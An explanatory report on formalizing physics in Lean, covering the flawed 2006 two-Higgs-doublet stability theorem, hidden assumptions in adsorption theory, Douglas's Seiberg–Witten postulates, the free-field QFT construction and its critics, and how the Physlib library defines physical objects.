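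The Higgs case is unusual by the standards of that discussion because the original authors answered and published a correction in the same journal within months, and because the theorem itself was false. Formalization more often finds a faulty proof of a true statement. For example, mathematicians preparing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem found and fixed an error in a sixty-year-old argument beneath a widely used branch of mathematics. Eberl recalled a harder case, in which nobody could easily repair the proof. The solution was to prove a stronger statement by a much more complicated route.

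*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*, a mathematics paper from August 2026, documents such a repair day by day. On 31 July its author asked an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to formalize almost the entire paper in Lean. By the next day the work had revealed gaps in the arguments for the cases of sizes three and four, which several separate AI reviews had missed. The model repaired both arguments. On 9 August a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still rested on extra hypotheses, which nobody had derived from the paper's own assumptions. Removing them took until the following day. Formalizing the proofs in Lean had exposed the gaps, but finding the extra hypotheses required comparing the formal statement with the written one.

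### From one paper to the literature

Tooby-Smith thinks the error may point to a wider problem. The paper was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize. He chose it because it was mathematical, which made it easy to formalize and likely to be right, and he did not suspect a mistake. If such a paper contains an error, he reasons, one might extrapolate that the physics literature contains many more. He calls this extrapolation worrying but does not estimate how many errors there are.

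Any estimate of the failure rate among papers would be of little use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the 2006 paper was the one failure among three papers drawn at random. The usual exact method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of all papers that would fail. If the true share were at the bottom of that range, a sample of three papers would include a failure only about one time in forty. If it were at the top, a sample of three would include fewer than two failures equally rarely. Even one failure in thirty papers would leave a range from about 0.1% to 17%.

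Estimating the error rate by stopping at the first error adds an upward bias. Suppose 5% of papers contain a serious error, and many groups each formalize one paper after another until they find an error. Each group then reports one divided by the number of papers it tried. These estimates would average about 16%, three times the true rate, because the few groups that find an error in their first paper report 100%. Tooby-Smith reports no such rate, but a reader who infers one from an error among the first papers tried is making a similar estimate.

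It is also unclear which way his choice of paper biases the sample. An easy, mathematical paper may be less likely than most to contain an error, but a single exception can refute its claims. Maniatis and colleagues offered an exact test for every potential in a family with fourteen parameters, so a single counterexample made the theorem false. A paper that estimates a decay rate to within ten per cent makes no such claim, and a comparable oversight at the edge of its assumptions might not count as an error.

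In Tooby-Smith's favour, the paper had been a standard reference for twenty years, and he found no sign in the literature that anyone doubted the theorem. Most papers have fewer readers, so their mistakes should be at least as likely to go unnoticed.

In his abstract, Tooby-Smith asks how many physics papers would not pass this higher level of scrutiny. The answer depends on what counts as a failure. If every unstated assumption and missing case counts, Eberl's experience with mathematics suggests that most papers would fail, and the Higgs paper hardly changes that estimate. But in his introduction Tooby-Smith writes of "many such errors", which suggests he means false main results. Mathematicians' experience gives less support to that claim, since most of the mistakes they find are easy to repair. One false theorem proves that such errors exist in respected papers and justifies looking for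 more, but it isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

A better estimate needs a count of everything checked, including what passed. Koppens (2026) provides one for a textbook in *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*, which applied an AI system to Nielsen and Chuang's standard text on quantum computation. The system formalized all but four of the 509 items it had to cover and corrected 24 errors, or roughly one for every 21 items. This rate does not carry over to research papers, because textbook errors range from misprints to false statements and papers go through less revision than a famous textbook. Nobody yet has a comparable count for physics papers.

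### Formal verification as a gold standard

Tooby-Smith also sees the error as a strong reason to make formal verification the gold standard for physics papers. One objection is that physicists already catch errors of this kind without it. Kannike (2018) corrected his stability test for the same model, in the case of real couplings, in an erratum to *Vacuum stability of a general scalar potential of a few fields*, published in the same journal. He had assumed that when the two doublets are parallel, only relative phases with a cosine of 1 or −1 need checking, but the minimum can lie at a phase in between, which adds a condition to the test. Like Maniatis and colleagues, he had overlooked a case, which made his test too lenient. The correction appeared two years after the paper, and Kannike reported that it did not change his plots of the allowed parameters.

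Other papers in the subfield have errata too. A 2015 erratum corrects a paper on stability with three doublets, and a 2025 erratum by Song and Qi corrects one on potentials with two real fields. Errata can correct anything from a misprint to a theorem, so these show that authors in the subfield go back to their work, but they give little indication of how often the main results fail.

Ordinary checking works best when a lot depends on the answer. In February 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and found a value 2.6 standard deviations from the Standard Model's prediction, which looked like a possible sign of new particles. Physics World's *Uncertainty over muon result* reports that theorists then found an algebraic error in the calculation behind the prediction, and the disagreement shrank. No proof assistant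 was involved, and the error mattered far more to physics than the one in the Higgs theorem.

This suggests a less alarming explanation, that the error may have survived for twenty years because it rarely made a difference, and readers check results most carefully when other things depend on them. But nobody knows in advance which results those will be. A theorem may do no harm until someone applies it to the one case where it fails, and that person will have the least reason to recheck it. Formalization has an advantage here because Lean requires a proof of the dull cases as well as the interesting ones.

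This case can't show how much Lean contributed to finding the error and how much was due to careful attention. Tooby-Smith went through the argument line by line, which few readers do with a twenty-year-old reference, and a patient mathematician working by hand might have found the same mistake. Measuring what Lean adds would require having one group re-derive a set of papers by hand and another formalize the same papers, then comparing the errors they find.

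By October 2026 Tooby-Smith and his co-authors had softened the description of the error. Krippendorf and colleagues write that the 2006 condition missed edge cases and was insufficient in a marginal case. They also concede that many physicists could reasonably see formalization as too much effort where expert checking appeared to be enough. Their case for formalization now rests more on AI, which can produce in minutes a derivation that an expert needs days to check. AI agents are also making formalization much less work.

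A recent release of AI-written mathematics offers weak evidence for that view. OpenAI published 722 papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and according to Xena all three were among the papers without Lean code. If the three retracted papers had been chosen at random from the 722, there would still be about a one in six chance that none of them had Lean code. The retractions may also not be independent, since a sign error accounts for all three.

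Even those who want more formal proofs disagree about what journals should require. A rule that every paper include code that Lean accepts would be easy to enforce, but an AI system could satisfy it by proving something slightly different from what the paper claims. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a successful check of an AI translation may therefore give no confidence in the original written proof. In physics, a translation can go wrong simply by assuming a critical step instead of proving it. *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark for proofs in quantum mechanics, describes this failure among others. If a translator had added a common lower bound for all directions to the hypotheses of the 2006 theorem, Lean would have accepted the proof and the error would have stayed hidden.

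Tooby-Smith avoided this by writing and checking the statements himself. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which presents a tool for formalizing research papers, leaves that responsibility to each paper's authors. The software points out gaps and suggests repairs, but the authors decide what each statement means and how to fix it, since only they know what they intended. With this approach, Maniatis and colleagues would have had to say before publication whether their lower bound could depend on the direction.

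## What must be assumed before physics can be proved

The Higgs theorem was unusually easy to state in Lean because it concerned one explicit polynomial in eight real numbers. Tooby-Smith did not have to define a quantum field or explain how to measure one. Most of theoretical physics lacks an equally explicit starting point. A formal proof needs definitions and premises, and physicists often leave theirs unstated, disagree about them, or have none that a mathematician would accept.

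The difficulty varies by theory. The physicist Michael Douglas compared several in a talk to mathematicians, *Physics and Formal Methods* (Douglas, 2019). The quantum mechanics of a fixed number of particles has a satisfactory rigorous definition. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, has one only as a series in powers of a small number, about 1/137. Yang–Mills theory, the basis of the Standard Model, has axioms from which mathematicians have derived very little. String theory has no complete definition.

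### Hidden assumptions in gas adsorption

Even a one-page derivation can have unstated premises. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of this with two theories of adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface.

The simpler theory, published by Irving Langmuir in 1918, treats the surface as a set of identical sites, each of which is vacant or holds one molecule. Molecules land at a rate k_ad·P·S, where P is the pressure and S the concentration of vacant sites. They leave at a rate k_d·A, where A is the concentration of occupied sites. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. With K = k_ad/k_d, the occupied fraction of the surface is then

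θ = A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP)

This takes a few lines of algebra on paper, but the Lean proof also needs two premises that the textbook derivation leaves out: S ≠ 0 and k_d ≠ 0. If k_d is zero, molecules never leave, so at any positive pressure the surface fills up and K is undefined. If S is zero but k_d is not, the equilibrium condition makes A zero too, so the surface has no sites and θ is 0/0.

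The manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues submitted for review used the symbol for vacant sites instead of the symbol for all sites in one equation. Neither they nor the reviewers noticed the error, but a reader of the preprint found it.

The second theory, which Brunauer, Emmett and Teller published in 1938 and chemists call BET, lets molecules pile up in any number of layers. The area of the i-th layer is proportional to xⁱ, where x is proportional to the pressure. The total amount of gas on the surface therefore involves the infinite sum

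x + 2x² + 3x³ + … = x/(1 − x)²

which is correct only if x lies between −1 and 1. The Lean theorem has 0 < x < 1 as an explicit premise. As x approaches 1, the predicted amount grows without limit. The 1938 paper identifies the pressure at which this happens with the saturation pressure, at which the gas condenses into a liquid. Bobbin and colleagues had trouble turning the paper's argument for this into a proof. They proved that the amount grows without limit at that pressure and took the identification itself as a premise.

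They also had to be careful with the order of quantifiers, which was the source of the error in the 2006 Higgs paper. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume is a constant k at a fixed temperature, so their definition puts "there is a k" before "for every state".

When a member of the group described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The theory does disagree with many measurements, even if its derivation is sound.

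### Approximations, infinities and experiments

A condition such as x < 1 is easy to add once someone notices it, but approximations can be harder to formalize. Tooby-Smith argues that a step in physics needs a precise formulation before Lean can handle it, but not a rigorous justification. A physicist who neglects a term can add the hypothesis that its coefficient is zero without justifying it. But a physicist may also accept replacing both 800 and 1,200 by 1,000, but not replacing 1,200 by 800. Ordinary equality can't express this, since 800 = 1,000 and 1,000 = 1,200 would give 800 = 1,200. Someone formalizing the argument can prove a bound on the error instead, though the original paper often didn't.

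Infinite series raise a different problem. In a comment on Woit's blog post *Formalization of QFT?* (2026), the mathematical physicist John Baez writes that the first several terms of a series in quantum field theory can match experiment very well. He adds that most experts agree the series diverges, so including more terms would eventually make the match worse. It is then unclear what number the theory predicts. Physicists stop after a few terms, but a formal definition has to specify where to stop. Mathlib assigns zero to any infinite sum that doesn't converge, so a careless definition would make the theory's prediction zero.

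The path integral, an average over every possible configuration of a field, is the most famous object of this kind. Nobody has defined it rigorously for most theories of interest. Tooby-Smith points out that physicists nevertheless follow definite steps to get from the formula that specifies a theory to the probability that two particles scatter. One could formalize those steps without the integral, but the resulting theorem would be about the procedure and would not show whether the procedure follows from anything deeper.

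Some premises come from experiments or from models fitted to experimental data. The muon calculation that went wrong before 2001 included a contribution that nobody could measure or calculate from first principles, so theorists used models. In his 2019 talk, Douglas said the mistake occurred when they combined results from different sources, one of which used a different convention. He thought formal verification might have caught it, but only if it covered the whole calculation, which no rigorous theory does.

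He also proposed the more ambitious goal of formalizing the link between a theory and its observations. Suppose that astronomers on Earth record the positions of the planets with a clock and a sextant. To prove that their readings agree or disagree with Newton's theory, a computer would need models of the Earth's surface, the observers' movements, how light travels and errors in the readings, none of which Newton's laws supply.

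### Starting where a paper starts

One response would be to find axioms for all of physics first, as the mathematician David Hilbert proposed in 1900. Woltzenlogel Paleo (2012), in *Physics and proof theory*, accepts many of the criticisms of that programme and suggests giving individual formal proofs a larger role. Bobbin and colleagues followed this suggestion by treating their work as a collection of derivations not based on a single set of axioms.

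Tooby-Smith has a similar policy for the library now called Physlib. He thinks an axiomatization is arguably the best starting point for any formalization, but that requiring one would rule out most of what physicists could formalize today. Contributors may instead start from the assumptions a paper or textbook would use and derive results from them. Others can later derive those assumptions from more basic ones.

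The library's file on the Higgs potential of the Standard Model takes the two coefficients as given, defines V by its formula, proves that V is smooth, and locates its minima. Tooby-Smith suggests deriving the formula from the symmetry of the Standard Model, which would take only a short argument. The symmetry can turn any doublet into any other of the same length, so V can depend only on ‖Φ‖. A polynomial in the field's components that depends only on the length is a polynomial in ‖Φ‖². Excluding powers of the field above the fourth, as physicists usually do, leaves only a constant, a multiple of ‖Φ‖² and a multiple of ‖Φ‖⁴. The formula would then be a theorem whose premises are the symmetry and the limit on powers. The results about the minima would still hold, because the potential would change only by a constant.

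Changing a starting point is safe only if the later results still follow. Tooby-Smith therefore wants contributors to improve an existing definition instead of writing a second one. Lean then rechecks everything that depends on the definition and immediately reports an error if the change breaks a later proof. The drawback is that whoever makes the change has to repair other people's proofs and persuade reviewers that the new version is better.

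It was enough to check the 2006 paper's derivation from its own starting point. The theorem was about a polynomial, so formalizing the underlying quantum field theory would have added nothing.

In other cases the starting point itself may be wrong. If a paper's potential omitted a term that the symmetry allows, every theorem about the shorter formula could still be correct. The promise to improve the foundations later may also be impossible to keep, because some theories have no rigorous foundation.

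### Listing the physical postulates

*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) addresses a result of this kind. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found the exact low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists trust their solution because several independent calculations agree with it. Before mathematicians could prove it from first principles, they would have to construct the supersymmetric theory, a task comparable to a Millennium Prize problem.

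At low energies, only a force resembling electromagnetism survives in this theory. Its strength depends on which of many possible vacuum states the system is in, and a complex number u labels them. A second complex number, τ, gives the strength of the force for each u. Its imaginary part must be positive, or the field could have negative kinetic energy. According to Seiberg and Witten, τ is the ratio of two integrals along closed paths on the curve

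y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is the energy scale at which the original force becomes strong. They reached this curve by physical reasoning, which Douglas turned into eight postulates:

| Postulate | Content |
|---|---|
| H0 | At low energies, only forces of the electromagnetic type remain, with electric and magnetic charges that take discrete values. |
| H1 | A single function, differentiable in the complex sense, determines the strengths of the forces, and the imaginary part of τ is positive. |
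| H2 | The low-energy description breaks down exactly where a charged particle becomes massless. |
| H3 | Following the theory around such a point relabels the charges in a way that depends on the massless particle. |
| H4 | Descriptions that differ only in which charges count as electric and which as magnetic are equivalent. |
| H5 | A discrete symmetry survives. In this theory it exchanges u and −u. |
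| H6 | Where the force is weak, its strength follows a known formula plus corrections of a prescribed form. |
| H7 | Changing Λ changes the theory in a prescribed way. |

These postulates are not independent. Douglas expects that in principle all of them follow from supersymmetry and a few facts about the original force.

In the code, the postulates are hypotheses in the theorem statements. Douglas reserves Lean's axioms for mathematics, and a dictionary defines each physical term as a mathematical object so that naming a term cannot add a physical assumption. For the theory above, he takes as axioms five classical theorems that Mathlib lacks, including Jacobi's inversion theorem for elliptic integrals. The command `#print axioms` therefore lists whichever of the five a theorem uses, but not the physical postulates.

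From these assumptions, Lean checked proofs of four main results:

- The curve is singular at exactly two values, u = Λ² and u = −Λ². (The right-hand side of its equation is (x² − u − Λ²)(x² − u + Λ²), and two of its roots coincide only at those values.)
- A suitable τ exists, at least over some region of u, and has an explicit formula in terms of elliptic integrals.
- Any other τ that meets the conditions is the same up to a relabelling of electric and magnetic charges.
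- Under some further conditions on the form of the curve, there can be only two singular points.

The uniqueness proof uses a classical function λ, which takes the same value at two couplings only if a relabelling turns one into the other. The postulates imply that

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²)

Any two solutions therefore have the same λ at every u, and near each point some relabelling turns one into the other. Complex-differentiable functions that agree near one point of a connected region agree throughout it, so the same relabelling works everywhere in the region.

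The fourth result establishes the number of singular points, which Seiberg and Witten had assumed. Douglas found that the relabelling of charges, together with positivity, allows only 2, 14, 26 and so on singular points. H7 rules out all of these except 2. Without the argument from relabelling and positivity, H7 would also have allowed 4.

### Testing the postulates

Lean cannot check whether the postulates are correct, so Douglas tested what he could in other ways. A separate program, which shares no code with the Lean files, ran 278 numerical checks to 30 to 40 digits. They covered the classical identities, the positions of the singular points and the formula for λ. Two mistakes were in the checking program itself. AI systems also compared the formal statements with the published sources. One proposed set of axioms for elliptic integrals passed 62 numerical checks, but a reviewing model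 still found three gaps. One axiom, for example, guaranteed a suitable value at each point but not that these values formed a smooth function.

Several early versions of the postulates had faults that Lean could not detect. The first draft treated τ as a function with one value for each u. Any such function with a positive imaginary part must be constant, so the draft described a theory without interactions. An early H3 required only that a certain relabelling exist, which it always does. An early H6 allowed arbitrary coefficients in its series of corrections, so the first coefficient could absorb any discrepancy and every function satisfied the postulate. For each "there exists" in a postulate, Douglas now asks what would stop someone from choosing an object just to satisfy it.

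H5 had the opposite fault, because nothing could satisfy it. Textbooks describe a symmetry that returns to its starting point after four steps, and Douglas first required exactly four. That is correct for the underlying field, but u behaves like the field's square. The symmetry therefore only changes the sign of u, and returns it to its starting value after two steps. With the original H5, every theorem that assumed the full list would have been true only because its assumptions could never all hold.

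A contradiction among the postulates makes only the theorems that assume them vacuous, but a contradiction among Lean's axioms would make every statement provable. Douglas risks the latter in his treatment of larger symmetry groups, where a single axiom asserts that a solution satisfying H0 to H6 exists and is unique. Because the axiom also covers the original theory, combining it with the faulty H5 would have made the entire development inconsistent. Even with sound postulates, the main theorems for larger groups add little, because the axiom already contains their conclusions. Douglas calls this part a skeleton and leaves the construction to future work.

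The best evidence of consistency would be an example that provably satisfies every postulate. Douglas has an explicit solution for the original theory that meets many of the conditions, but he has yet to construct the function that H1 requires or to verify H3. Postulates can also be too weak. When he added matter to the theory, he found that made-up data satisfied his conditions just as well as the real solution would.

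The main drawback of this approach is the work of getting the list of assumptions right, but critics then have a definite list to challenge. Some of the assumptions could also become theorems. H2 relies on a lower limit for a particle's mass in terms of its charges, and Douglas thinks Lean could derive this limit from the algebra of supersymmetry with ordinary linear algebra. The existence of the full quantum theory would remain an assumption.

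### Constructing a theory from mathematics alone

The most demanding approach assumes no physics. Mathematicians define what counts as a quantum field theory, construct an object and prove that it fits the definition. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formalization of QFT* for the simplest case, a free field whose particles have mass but never interact.

They worked in four-dimensional Euclidean space, where time becomes a fourth direction of space. This standard change of variables turns the path integral into something like a probability distribution over fields φ:

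dμ(φ) ~ exp(−S(φ)) ∏ dφ(x), with S(φ) = ½∫ [(∂φ)² + m²φ²] d⁴x

Fields with a large S are improbable. Taken literally, the formula is meaningless, because the product over all points x would have to be a uniform measure on an infinite-dimensional space, and no such measure exists. The field is also too irregular to have a value at a point, but its weighted average φ(f) does make sense, where f is a smooth function that falls off quickly at large distances.

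The construction therefore begins with these averages. For a free field, each φ(f) should follow a bell curve with mean zero and a variance C(f, f), given by an explicit formula that contains the mass. If so, the average value of exp(iφ(f)) must be

χ(f) = exp(−½ C(f, f))

A theorem of the mathematician Robert Minlos then gives the distribution. If a function χ is continuous, equals 1 at f = 0 and satisfies a positivity condition, exactly one probability measure on generalized fields has these averages.

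It remains to show that this measure describes a quantum field theory. Douglas and colleagues used five axioms from a textbook by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe:

- **OS0, analyticity.** The average of exp(iφ(f)) depends on f in a way that extends smoothly to complex values.
- **OS1, regularity.** That average doesn't grow too quickly as f grows.
- **OS2, Euclidean invariance.** Translations, rotations and reflections leave the distribution unchanged.
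- **OS3, reflection positivity.** If one multiplies a quantity that depends on the field at positive times by the complex conjugate of its mirror image at negative times, the average is never negative. This rules out negative probabilities when time becomes ordinary again.
- **OS4, ergodicity.** Averaging over a long time gives the same result as averaging over all fields, so the theory has only one vacuum.

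The theorem is that, for every positive mass, some probability measure on generalized fields over four-dimensional Euclidean space has the free field's variances and satisfies all five axioms. The first release assumed three mathematical results, including Minlos's theorem. Later releases proved two of them and avoided the third, so the theorem now depends only on Lean and Mathlib.

This is the strongest guarantee of the three approaches, since no physical postulate remains that could be false or inconsistent, but the definitions can still be wrong. The group first wrote the covariance, the function behind C(f, f), in the form physicists usually use, an integral of 1/(p² + m²) over all momenta p. That integral does not converge absolutely, and it can evaluate to zero in Lean. With zero variance, the field would be zero everywhere with certainty, and that trivial theory satisfies all five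 axioms. Lean could therefore have accepted a final theorem that was only about the zero field. Ron Nissim, a mathematician in the group, noticed the problem, and they replaced the integral with a formula that has a definite value.

The match with the textbook also depends partly on an argument that isn't formalized in Lean. The formal version of OS4 covers a smaller class of quantities than Glimm and Jaffe's version, and Douglas and colleagues explain in prose why the full version follows.

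The project took a lot of work for so simple a theory: four people spent about nine months on it, even though AI systems wrote much of the code. The theorem also applies only in Euclidean space. The Osterwalder–Schrader reconstruction theorem recovers a quantum theory with ordinary time, but the group had not formalized it when they published their paper.

### Woit's objection

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected to the claim to have "formalized QFT" (quantum field theory), because physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. The axioms of Glimm and Jaffe require a probability measure, which Woit calls a "measure-theoretical straight-jacket". This requirement suits fields described by a single real number at each point but not the gauge fields and fermions of the Standard Model. He suspects that Osterwalder and Schrader's original axioms,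 which do not involve measures, would have made the free field too easy to be worth formalizing. Nobody doubted the theorem anyway. He thinks progress requires a new definition of quantum field theory, and fears that formalization will keep young physicists busy with an existing definition that has brought no progress for decades.

The physicist Erhard Seiler, who has written a book on the subject, agreed in the comments that there is no physical reason to require a probability measure. The requirement excludes, for example, some theories of matter at high density. He added that even Osterwalder and Schrader's axioms are not fully suitable for gauge theories. Douglas and colleagues chose Glimm and Jaffe's definition mainly because Mathlib covers probability fairly well, while its theory of operators on Hilbert spaces, which another definition would need, was not yet sufficient.

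In the best reply, a commenter who signed as A.J. argued that even if the group chose the wrong axioms, they produced a checked proof of Minlos's theorem and the mathematics around it. Many other fields use these results, and the early literature on them is becoming hard to read. The results will remain useful whatever definition physicists eventually adopt. This argument answers the charge that the work was pointless, but not the complaint about the phrase. "Formalized the free scalar field" would be accurate, and is close to the description in the paper's abstract.

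Other commenters defended the larger programme. Baez argued that without a rigorous theory of the strong force, physicists can't be sure when their approximations are good. When others complained of stagnation, Arnold Neumaier replied that Fermat's Last Theorem also took centuries to prove, and nobody changed the question. But he agreed with Woit that formalization doesn't make the important ideas clearer to people.

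Douglas and colleagues do not expect constructions like theirs to reach the main theories of particle physics soon. They call leaving those theories out "hardly an acceptable limitation" and suggest that physicists write down postulates and explore what follows from them. Douglas published his Seiberg–Witten postulates four months later.

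## How Physlib turns physics into checked definitions

Whatever starting point a physicist chooses, someone has to write it in Lean before anyone can prove anything from it. Douglas and colleagues did this for one quantum field. Physlib's contributors want to define the common objects of physics once, so that later authors can import them, as mathematicians import groups and integrals from Mathlib.

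### From HepLean to Physlib

Tooby-Smith started the library in 2024 while working at Cornell University and called it HepLean, after HEP, the usual abbreviation for high-energy physics. In the founding paper, *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024), he hoped it would make results easier to find, help people and AI systems prove new ones, allow quick checks of papers for mathematical errors, and give students a new way to learn. Physicists often have to search many papers for a known result. A library keeps everything on one subject in one place, and Lean's search tools can find a theorem from the form of its statement.

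The first version covered quark mixing, the Higgs field, and anomaly cancellation, a set of equations that the charges of particles must satisfy for a theory to be consistent. By May 2025 Tooby-Smith was at Reykjavik University and the library had become PhysLean, with all of physics as its scope. By March 2026 he was at Bath, and PhysLean was merging with Lean-QuantumInfo, which contains the quantum Stein's lemma, to form Physlib. The two halves now share a repository but very little code, and the quantum-information half still has its own conventions and review process.

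The library now also includes tensors, perturbative quantum field theory, units, and parts of string-inspired model building. Its branch on Wick's theorem already had 929 lemmas in May 2025. Reservoir (2026), an index of Lean packages, lists the compiled library at 174 megabytes in June 2026.

Seven maintainers run the project, including Tooby-Smith and the three people who wrote the Stein's lemma proof. Anyone can submit a change, and the maintainers review it and ask for revisions until they are ready to accept it. Physlib's rules require a physical explanation of every definition and file. They also limit the library to mainstream physics and forbid ties to any company or particular AI tool.

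AI-written code is welcome, and a separate area called PhyslibAlpha makes it easier to contribute. After some automated checks, a reviewer looks over each submission once to check that it is mainstream physics, seems reasonable, adds no axioms and is in the right place. The maintainers don't promise to repair this code if a later change breaks it. PhyslibAlpha builds on the core library, but the core doesn't depend on PhyslibAlpha, so a poor definition there cannot spread to the core. The arrangement makes sense because people still have to read the definitions, even though the kernel can check proofs as fast as an AI system writes them.

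### Building a definition

Tooby-Smith's code for the two-Higgs-doublet model shows how such definitions fit together. Tooby-Smith began with the doublets:

```
abbrev HiggsVec := EuclideanSpace ℂ (Fin 2)

structure TwoHiggsDoublet where
  Φ1 : HiggsVec
  Φ2 : HiggsVec
```

`Fin 2` is a type with two members, so `HiggsVec` is Mathlib's space of vectors with two complex components. A pair of complex numbers would hold the same data, but Mathlib's space comes with lengths, inner products and theorems about them, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A structure groups several pieces of data under one name, and `TwoHiggsDoublet` groups the two doublets. If `H` has type `TwoHiggsDoublet`, then `H.Φ1` is its first doublet.

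A second structure, `PotentialParameters`, holds the potential's fourteen real numbers as six real parameters and four complex ones. The potential is then a function of both structures:

```
def potential (P : PotentialParameters) (H : TwoHiggsDoublet) : ℝ :=
  massTerm P H + quarticTerm P H
```

Physicists often end a line of the potential with "+ h.c.", which means adding the complex conjugate of what came before so that the total is real. In Lean, the sum of two complex numbers is still typed as complex even when its imaginary part is zero, but `potential` has to return a real number. Tooby-Smith therefore wrote out both terms and took the real part of their sum.

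The one-line definition of stability comes last. It can hold the parameters fixed while the doublets vary because the two are in separate structures.

Tooby-Smith proved a set of lemmas around these definitions. Programmers call such a set an API (application programming interface), the tools through which other people use a piece of code. One lemma is that the Gram matrix equals its own conjugate transpose. Any 2×2 matrix with this property is a combination, with real coefficients, of the identity and the three Pauli matrices, which physicists use to describe spin. K₀, K₁, K₂ and K₃ are twice those coefficients. In the code, the definition of these four numbers takes the proof of the lemma as an input, because the coefficients of a matrix without this property need not be real.

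Further lemmas prove the restrictions K₀ ≥ 0 and |**K**| ≤ K₀ and their converse. Another lemma proves that two pairs of doublets have the same four numbers exactly when a gauge transformation turns one pair into the other. The stability argument doesn't depend on this last lemma, but a physicist studying the model's symmetries would need it.

Some objects need an extra step because several mathematical descriptions can represent the same physics. The Cabibbo–Kobayashi–Maskawa (CKM) matrix, one of the first objects in HepLean, is a 3×3 unitary matrix that describes how the weak force turns one type of quark into another. Changing the phase of a quark field multiplies a row or column of this matrix by a complex number of absolute value 1, but does not affect any measurement. Tooby-Smith therefore defined when two matrices are equivalent and used Lean to form a new type in which equivalent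 matrices count as one object.

To define a function on the new type, an author must prove that equivalent matrices give the same value. Consider the product

V_us V_cb V_ub* V_cs*

where the letters name the quarks and a star marks a complex conjugate. Its imaginary part measures how differently quarks and antiquarks behave. Row u appears once plain and once conjugated, and so do row c, column s and column b, so all the phases cancel and the proof goes through. For the single entry V_us the same proof would fail, as it should, because the phase of that entry has no physical meaning.

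### Why the lemmas matter more than the final theorem

The 2006 Higgs paper is a good argument for working this way. Its main theorem was false, so someone who wanted only to prove it would have ended up with little more than a counterexample. But the lemmas leading to the theorem were true, and Tooby-Smith used them for his corrected criterion. Anyone looking for a simpler criterion can start from the potential written as a polynomial in four numbers.

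Proving lemmas also tests the definitions. Suppose someone had forgotten the factor of 2 and defined K₁ as Re Φ₁†Φ₂. The inequality |**K**| ≤ K₀ would still hold, but its converse would not. For example, no doublets would give K₀ = K₁ = 1, because Re Φ₁†Φ₂ can be at most half of K₀. Trying to prove the converse would have exposed the mistake.

This protection covers the proofs but leaves gaps in the definitions. In the founding paper, Tooby-Smith wrote that results in the library can't have a missing factor of 2 or a wrong sign, which is too strong for the definitions. For example, the ½ in front of λ₁ in the Higgs potential is a convention. If an author left it out everywhere, every proof could still succeed, but the results would disagree with papers that include it.

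Users also benefit when a contributor improves a definition, because they all get the improvement, whereas a proof in the appendix of a paper stays as its author left it. It is still unclear how much outsiders will use the library. Reservoir's *Physlib* page lists only two packages that build on it, one on algorithms and one in which AI systems write and review the code while people write the plans. Reuse within the library is easier to find. For instance, the Higgs code uses the same Pauli matrices as Tooby-Smith's earlier work on tensors.

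### Index notation

A tensor is an array of numbers that changes in a prescribed way when an observer turns or moves at a different speed. A vector has one index and a matrix has two, and in relativity each index usually takes four values, one for time and three for space. Physicists write

A^μν S_μν

for the sum of all sixteen products of matching components. The repeated letters, once up and once down, tell the reader to sum.

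Letters have no such meaning in Lean. A formal statement has to specify which slot of A goes with which slot of S and contain a proof that the two may be summed. An equation must also match the slots on the left with those on the right, because T^μν = T^νμ is true only for some T, while T^μν = T^μν is trivial.

Tooby-Smith (2024), in *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4*, closed this gap in two stages. An author types something close to the usual notation:

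```
{A | μ ν ⊗ S | μ ν}ᵀ
```

A program called an elaborator turns this line into a tree. A and S are at the bottom, a node above multiplies them, and two more nodes each sum over a pair of slots. A function then computes the tensor the tree represents. Authors write their proofs about trees because they can replace any branch with one of equal value without changing the value of the whole tree.

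The line an author types doesn't show whether an index is up or down, because the tensor's type already records it. If the author tries to sum over two upper indices, Lean can't prove that the slots match and reports an error.

Physicists use several families of tensors. To avoid repeating the work for each, Tooby-Smith defined a "tensor species" as a record of everything a family needs: its number system, its symmetry group, its kinds of index, which kinds can be summed together, and how to convert one kind into another. The family he implemented first has six kinds of index, two for ordinary vectors in relativity and four for the two-component objects that describe left-handed and right-handed particles such as electrons.

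A short example shows the cost. Suppose A changes sign when its two indices are swapped and S doesn't. Then

A^μν S_μν = −A^νμ S_νμ = −A^μν S_μν

and a number that equals its own negative is zero. The second step only renames the indices, which takes no effort on paper. The Lean proof has twelve rewriting steps before the final comparison of the two sides. Two of them use the assumptions about A and S, three carry the minus sign to the top of the tree, and the other seven deal with the order of slots and sums. Tooby-Smith planned tactics to automate such steps.

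Nobody has verified the elaborator. If it paired the wrong slots, Lean would accept a valid proof about a different formula. A careful reader can catch this by reading the tree, but few physicists would want to. The first version of the notation also covered only tensors at a single point, not fields that vary in space and time.

### Wick's theorem

Quantum field theory uses operators that create and annihilate particles, and the order of these operators can change the result. To calculate how particles scatter, physicists need products in time order, with later operators to the left of earlier ones. But products are much easier to evaluate in normal order, with the creation parts to the left of the annihilation parts, because a normal-ordered product of fields averages to zero in empty space.

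Wick's theorem, published in 1950, connects the two. A time-ordered product equals a sum over all the ways of pairing off some, all or none of its operators. Each pair contributes a factor called a contraction, and the unpaired operators stay in normal order. For four operators, the sum has ten terms: one with no pairs, six with one pair and three with two. In empty space, only the three terms with two pairs are nonzero. Physicists can derive Feynman diagrams from the theorem, with each contraction drawn as a line.

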